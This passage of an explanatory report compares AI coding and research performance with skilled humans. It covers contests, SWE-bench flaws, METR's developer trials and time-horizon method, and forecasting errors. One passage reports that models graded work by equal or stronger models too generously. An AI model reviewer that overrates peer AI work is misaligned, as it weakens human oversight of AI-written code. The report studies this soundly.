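| Average human contestant | 1,260 | 1,414 | 24% |

Both models have higher ratings than the average contestant, but their average performance is clearly worse. Another model, which could test and refine its programs, earned a rating in the top 11.8% of contestants, but the researchers consider that rating an overestimate for the same reason.

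The averages in the table are unfair to the models in a different way, because the models wrote each program in one go, for less than a dollar per problem, while the human contestants had hours or weeks to improve theirs.

### Live contests

AI companies have since entered live contests, where the problems are new and the time limit applies to everyone. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where twelve leading contestants had ten hours to work on one optimisation problem.

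In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of problems with exact answers. At the September 2025 finals, the best human team solved 11 of 12 problems, a version of Google's Gemini solved 10, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. That December, an agent from Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Bench, won a four-hour AtCoder contest against about 800 people, at a reported cost of around $1,300.

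Google and OpenAI kept to the ICPC's five-hour limit, but they did not publish how much computing power they used. A time limit constrains software that can write many programs at once less than it constrains three students sharing one keyboard. OpenAI also used two models, GPT-5 and an unreleased one that chose which solutions to submit. The result is strong evidence that AI can solve this kind of problem within five hours, but an employer can't tell from it what the same success would cost.

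The contestants were also students, although among the best in the world. An ICPC problem comes with a complete description and needs a short new program that nobody has to maintain.

### SWE-bench and its tests

SWE-bench, which a team led from Princeton University released in 2023, is closer to ordinary programming than contest problems are. It uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the changes that fixed them. A model receives a project's code and one of these reports, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Software then runs the tests that came with the original fix, plus others that check whether anything else broke. In 2024, OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies soon routinely cited in product announcements.

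Each task comes from a real fix that a person made, so the human score is 100% by construction. This is a poor baseline for claims that AI matches human experts, because the person who made the fix often knew the project well and could discuss the problem with others, and the tests were usually written to suit that person's solution.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and judged that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Those 82 or so tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task properly might score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to pass the faulty tests.

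A model can pass a task by remembering the original fix. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. A score near 90% might therefore reflect contamination as well as skill.

Other tests are too lenient. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that about 8% of the solutions the benchmark accepted failed the project's full set of tests. The two kinds of fault push scores in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out for every model.

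### Would anyone accept the code?

Even perfect tests check only what a program does, but the maintainers of an open-source project also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and broken conventions, according to the news digest *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

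METR also collected a human baseline, which makes this study more useful than most of its kind. The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about code, just as GDPval's experts disagreed about reports and spreadsheets. Measured against that baseline, a model with 34% of its changes approved would be doing half as well as people. METR's estimate that about half would be rejected already accounts for this.

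The study probably understates what the models could have contributed. Maintainers who dislike a change normally ask the human contributor to improve it, but the models had only one attempt. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be much lower.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's best-known study tested whether AI helps programmers. In early 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

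Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet already being able to solve more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified. A model can produce a working fix and still slow down someone who knows the code well, because that person has to write the request, wait, check the result and often repair it. The developers' mistaken belief that AI saved them time matters just as much, because a company that relied on their estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

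From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. These are the results of both:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the second row does not prove an 18% productivity gain, although some people read it that way. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) says METR made no claim of such a gain. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

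Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Others took part but held back tasks, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had done this. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks can make the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure 10%.

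The raw figures are therefore probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers could partly predict where AI would help, and the tasks they held back were probably ones where it would have helped most.

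METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Time became harder to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, although the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

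The 19% slowdown is therefore still a sound result about early-2025 tools and programmers who knew their projects unusually well, but it is a bad guide to programming today.

METR has since tried a design that people don't need to be persuaded to join. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR let everyone use AI but randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

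A fixed task prevents people from choosing which work to submit. But this pilot used only one task, with a clear numerical goal. Because it compared two models with each other, it can't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI.

### Models against skilled people in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's latest comparisons, public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* that METR's researchers had trouble finding any expert who could beat the best models on some of these tasks.

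This is much stronger evidence than a high SWE-bench score, because people attempted the same kind of work and did worse. But for 31 of the 36 harder tasks METR added to its collection, specialists only estimated how long a person would need, because measuring it would have taken too much time or required too rare a skill.

The models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of its staff's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models kept proposing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when METR asked for something else. Antipov adds that some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, came close to an acceptable standard, whereas every model's attempts a year earlier had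 been plainly inadequate.

In another task, models rated critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models outdid METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes for each, but no public model reached the level of experts who had 15 minutes. Whether models beat experts on this task therefore depends on how much time the experts get.

Models also gave overly high grades to work by models as good as themselves or better, though their grades for weaker models' work matched the researchers' fairly well. Opus 5.5, for example, scored some of GPT-6 Astra's test designs 0.2 points higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overgrading is a problem for any company that hopes to have AI review the code its best AI writes, although code is easier to review in one respect, because the reviewer can run it.

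EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat an expert's solution on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. In each run, the model started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve or replace it using development data. Hidden test cases determined the final score.

| Model | Tasks on which it beat the expert solution |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
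| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is too large to be luck. The 95% interval for 86 out of 100 is about 79 to 93, and the model won by more than five points on 72 tasks. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain, because each model attempted each task only once.

Beating an expert solution is harder to interpret, because the models competed against a finished program and the expert who wrote it did not get another 12 hours to improve it. An expert may stop once a program is good enough for the research it serves, while the model keeps working to raise the score. All four models beat most of the reference solutions, which suggests that many of those solutions had room for improvement. A fairer contest would give experts the same starting program, data and time limit.

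That would make the comparison fairer, but it might not change the outcome. Scientists who need a faster or more accurate program already have the expert's version, and a better one would be useful to them however the model produced it. The result doesn't cover deciding what to compute, collecting new data or running physical experiments.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Tasks from people's real jobs give lower success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, the company estimates how often its coding agents finish tasks from its own researchers without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures, sorted by how long a person would need:

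| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Because these rates are so far apart, the overall success rate depends on what researchers ask for. If they gave agents only these two kinds of work, raising monitoring from 40% to 70% of requests would raise the success rate from 47% to 63%, even if the agents were no better at either. The real mix may have shifted toward harder work instead, since OpenAI describes its agents as taking on increasingly complex tasks. In that case, the improvement since March would be larger than it looks.

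These figures have no human baseline. Researchers also abandon tasks, ask colleagues for help and get things wrong, and nobody has measured how often an OpenAI researcher finishes a four-hour task alone. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot, but those failures can be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest use was up to $23,000 a day.

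Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict that. The definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate, so a system that fails most of these tasks when working alone can still meet it.

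*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion about how long a task can be before agents fail more than 20% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal data suggest, and 41 times higher than Google's. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than test tasks, and one this large is a good reason not to read a benchmark result as a description of office work. But the two kinds of data also differ in who picks the tasks and who decides what counts as success, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with ability.

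### What companies cite, and what they do

AI companies advertise coding models with benchmark scores, while companies that use the models tend to talk about productivity or the amount of code. In December 2024, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said the company would add no software engineers the next year because AI had raised its engineers' productivity by more than 30%. Salesforce also sells AI products, so the remark was partly advertising. METR's first trial, which began two months later, shows how much such impressions can differ from measurements.

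Figures for the share of code written by AI vary widely with what people count. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code had authored about 4% of commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. That figure leaves out other AI tools and any Claude Code commits that don't name it, so it is a poor measure of AI's total share.

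Anthropic has reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Nobody should conclude that they did eight times as much research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, agents make it eight times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, the researcher gets through

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as much work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree.

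Epoch AI measured programming output in estimated hours of human work instead of lines of code. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of such work. Nobody could do that much in a day without AI, though a contributor could submit several days' work at once. The models may misjudge human effort, but an error that stays constant over time would not by itself produce a rising trend.

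The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while that of older developers held up. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, whose tasks tend to be small and well specified, like those in benchmarks.

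But the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, well before models could do much of a junior developer's job. Interest rates had just risen, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground relative to others at the same firms, so general cutbacks can't fully explain the decline. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to replace them soon, and a headline about a model beating programmers could encourage that decision whether or not the model can do the work.

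## How expert comparisons enter AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI often depend on comparisons with skilled people. Some forecasting questions get their official answer when a model passes a human score. Some forecasters extend the trend in AI performance until it reaches a human level. Some surveys ask experts when AI will outperform professionals. In each case, someone has to decide which people the AI must beat, and that choice can change the forecast date.

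How much the choice of human score changes the forecast date depends on how fast AI is improving. On the science benchmark GPQA, experts' original score was 65% and their adjusted score was 74%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 39% when the benchmark came out in late 2023, and that scores then rose by 48.9 points in a year. At that pace, models would cover the nine points between the two human scores in about two months. At three points a year, they would take three years.

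### What counts as beating the forecasters

AI also competes with experts at forecasting itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Whether it has done so depends on the rule used to compare them.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), parity meant that the two were statistically indistinguishable. Microsoft defined parity the same way for translation, and the definition has the same weakness here.

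A contest that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus shows how much the rule matters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was nowhere near statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Here is how the institute's definition and three alternatives would apply to those results:

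| AI has caught up when | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The two teams don't differ significantly (the institute's definition) | Yes |
| The bot team outscores the professional team | No |
| The best bot outscores the best professional | No |
| The best bot outscores most of the professionals | Yes |

A forecast that AI would catch up by summer 2026 was therefore right or wrong depending on the exact rule used to judge it. The choice of rule mattered less a year earlier, when the bot team trailed by 20 points.

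### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting tracks METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances very quickly.

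METR calculates the time horizon like this:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can score automatically. In March 2026 it had about 230, which would take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)). If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates one.
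3. It has the model attempt each task several times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time.
5. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. It plots this figure for many models against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

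The fitted curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is therefore two hours.

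A model with an eight-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, though it usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

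The curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

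### The people METR timed

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work quickly. But they start each task with little background, like a new hire. METR therefore thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need for similar work in their own job. An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace someone who knows the project well would need to use shorter human times, which would give the models shorter time horizons.

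Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in two and eight hours, and the other two give up. METR records four hours, although half of these skilled people couldn't do the task. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, some of METR's contractors gave up, others submitted wrong answers, and others ran into an eight-hour limit. The limit removes slow people who would have succeeded eventually, so it also makes the recorded times too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

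If skilled people often fail too, a model with a 50% success rate may already be as reliable as they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This alternative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, and it suggests that models will match human reliability at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. The comparison may make the models look better than they are, because a contractor can abandon a frustrating task, while an employee usually has to find a way to finish it or ask a colleague for help.

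The human times are also imprecise. METR's March analysis estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task can rank among the longest partly because its recorded time was too high. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

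A small number of tasks can also have a large effect on the measured trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' time horizons rose from about one hour to four during 2025, a range that contained only 14 tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026), although the models had not changed.

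### What a wrong baseline does to a date

If all of METR's human times are too long by the same factor, *k*, every model's time horizon is also too long by *k*. The trend line keeps its slope, but models need an extra log₂(*k*) doublings to reach any given task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is 3.6 × log₂(*k*) months.

For example, a forecaster might want to know when models will complete half of all tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the task length would have to double about 2.6 times (log₂(167/27)), which would take nine and a half months if the trend holds.

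| Recorded human times are | Extra doublings | Delay | Models reach one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | None | September 2027 |
| Twice the true times | 1 | 3.6 months | December 2027 |
| Five times the true times | 2.3 | 8.4 months | May 2028 |

If the recorded times are too short, the date moves earlier by the same amount. These shifts are small because progress is fast. With the old doubling time of seven months, a fivefold error would have delayed the date by 16 months.

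Even a small shift can change how a forecasting question resolves. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) writes that most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, and that models reached this level in April. A question about whether models would reach three hours by the end of the year would therefore resolve yes if it used METR's published figure.

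The answer of yes depends on comparing models with people who are new to each task. If people who knew the project would need half as long, and the 80% horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% one, models measured against them would have reached three hours in about August. If such people would need only a fifth as long, the date would be around the end of December, and the answer could easily be no.

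An error that grows with the length of the task matters more, because it changes the slope of the trend, so the forecast error grows the further ahead someone looks. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-hour tasks, twice the true length for tasks it records as 16 hours, and four times the true length for tasks it records as 256 hours. The true lengths are then 1, 8 and 64 hours. The recorded horizon doubles eight times in going from 1 hour to 256, but over the same period the true horizon doubles only six times, from 1 hour to 64, so it doubles every 4.8 months instead of every 3.6. Models would reach 64-hour tasks about 7 months later than the trend line implies, and 512-hour tasks about 11 months later.

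There is some reason to suspect an error of this kind. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks more often have estimated times than measured ones, and METR's latest update relied on estimates for most of its harder tasks. But the error could also be in the opposite direction. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and real progress is faster than the trend. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but had no data to test it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation the reanalysis did test, so it is better established than any single model's horizon.

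Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal steps on METR's scale wouldn't be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress through the 2-to-30-minute range look faster than it was. It can't explain the more recent growth, because the best model of March 2025 already had a time horizon of about an hour, and within a year Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

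### How the forecasts turned out

Todd scored forecasts of the past 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

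| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
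| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts of the two benchmark scores were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The misses aren't independent, because anyone who expected AI in general to improve slowly would have got most of the rows wrong. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, but included some that were about right or possibly too high, such as a prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

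The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was weak evidence against the forecast. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks. People who have underestimated AI several times can also overcorrect.

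### Whether doubts about benchmarks made forecasters too cautious

Doubts about benchmarks can explain only some of these mistakes. They can't easily explain why people underestimated scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, because a forecaster who thinks that models do well on tests by memorising answers or exploiting patterns should predict higher scores. Todd's simpler explanation is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one.

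Doubts about whether benchmark results carry over to new work probably did affect forecasts of AI solving open problems in mathematics. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. That doubt was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Similar doubts about medicine or law may still be right, because a treatment plan can't be checked step by step the way a proof can.

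Forecasts for professional work as a whole remain much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported an April and May survey that asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

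The word "every" accounts for some of that gap. If AI surpassed professionals in 99 occupations by 2032 and in the hundredth in 2050, the correct answer would be 2050. The milestone would also be very hard to check, since someone would have to find and test top professionals in every occupation. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and OpenAI did not select the experts' work to represent the 90th percentile.

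The participants also answered before that autumn's mathematical results, and forecasters like them had underestimated the pace of progress on nearly everything in Todd's table. Both facts suggest the true date may be earlier than 2047. They don't show how much earlier, because most of Todd's evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, while many occupations consist largely of work that is hard to score.

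### From benchmark scores to wider effects

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The surprising growth in revenue is compatible with this, because $100 billion a year is a huge amount for two companies but less than 0.1% of the world economy. Benchmark progress has so far come with faster growth in AI spending but no visible change in total output.

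Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. For example, officers in the Kenyan clinics often didn't fully follow the AI's advice, although most of it was sound.

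The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, slow institutions aren't the only reason for the delay, because AI may still be unable to do much of the work that benchmarks leave out. If institutions are the main obstacle, a new company built around AI should quickly outperform its older competitors, but if AI can't do the open-ended work, the new company will struggle too.

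Naam provides evidence of the gap between test tasks and real ones. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon suggested by OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes.

The extrapolation seems to account for part of that gap. If the 80% horizon was about three hours in mid-April and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about seven hours by September, not 26.7. But seven hours is still about 35 times as long as 12 minutes. The real tasks were messier, and some may have been impossible for anyone, so this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. It does mean that a forecaster can't read directly from METR's trend line when AI will do a month of real work.

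The exact date when a model passes a human baseline may not matter much for the economy as a whole. If hospitals and law firms take ten years to reorganise around AI, an eight-month error in that date makes little difference to when patients and clients notice a change. The date matters more inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost at once. Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.
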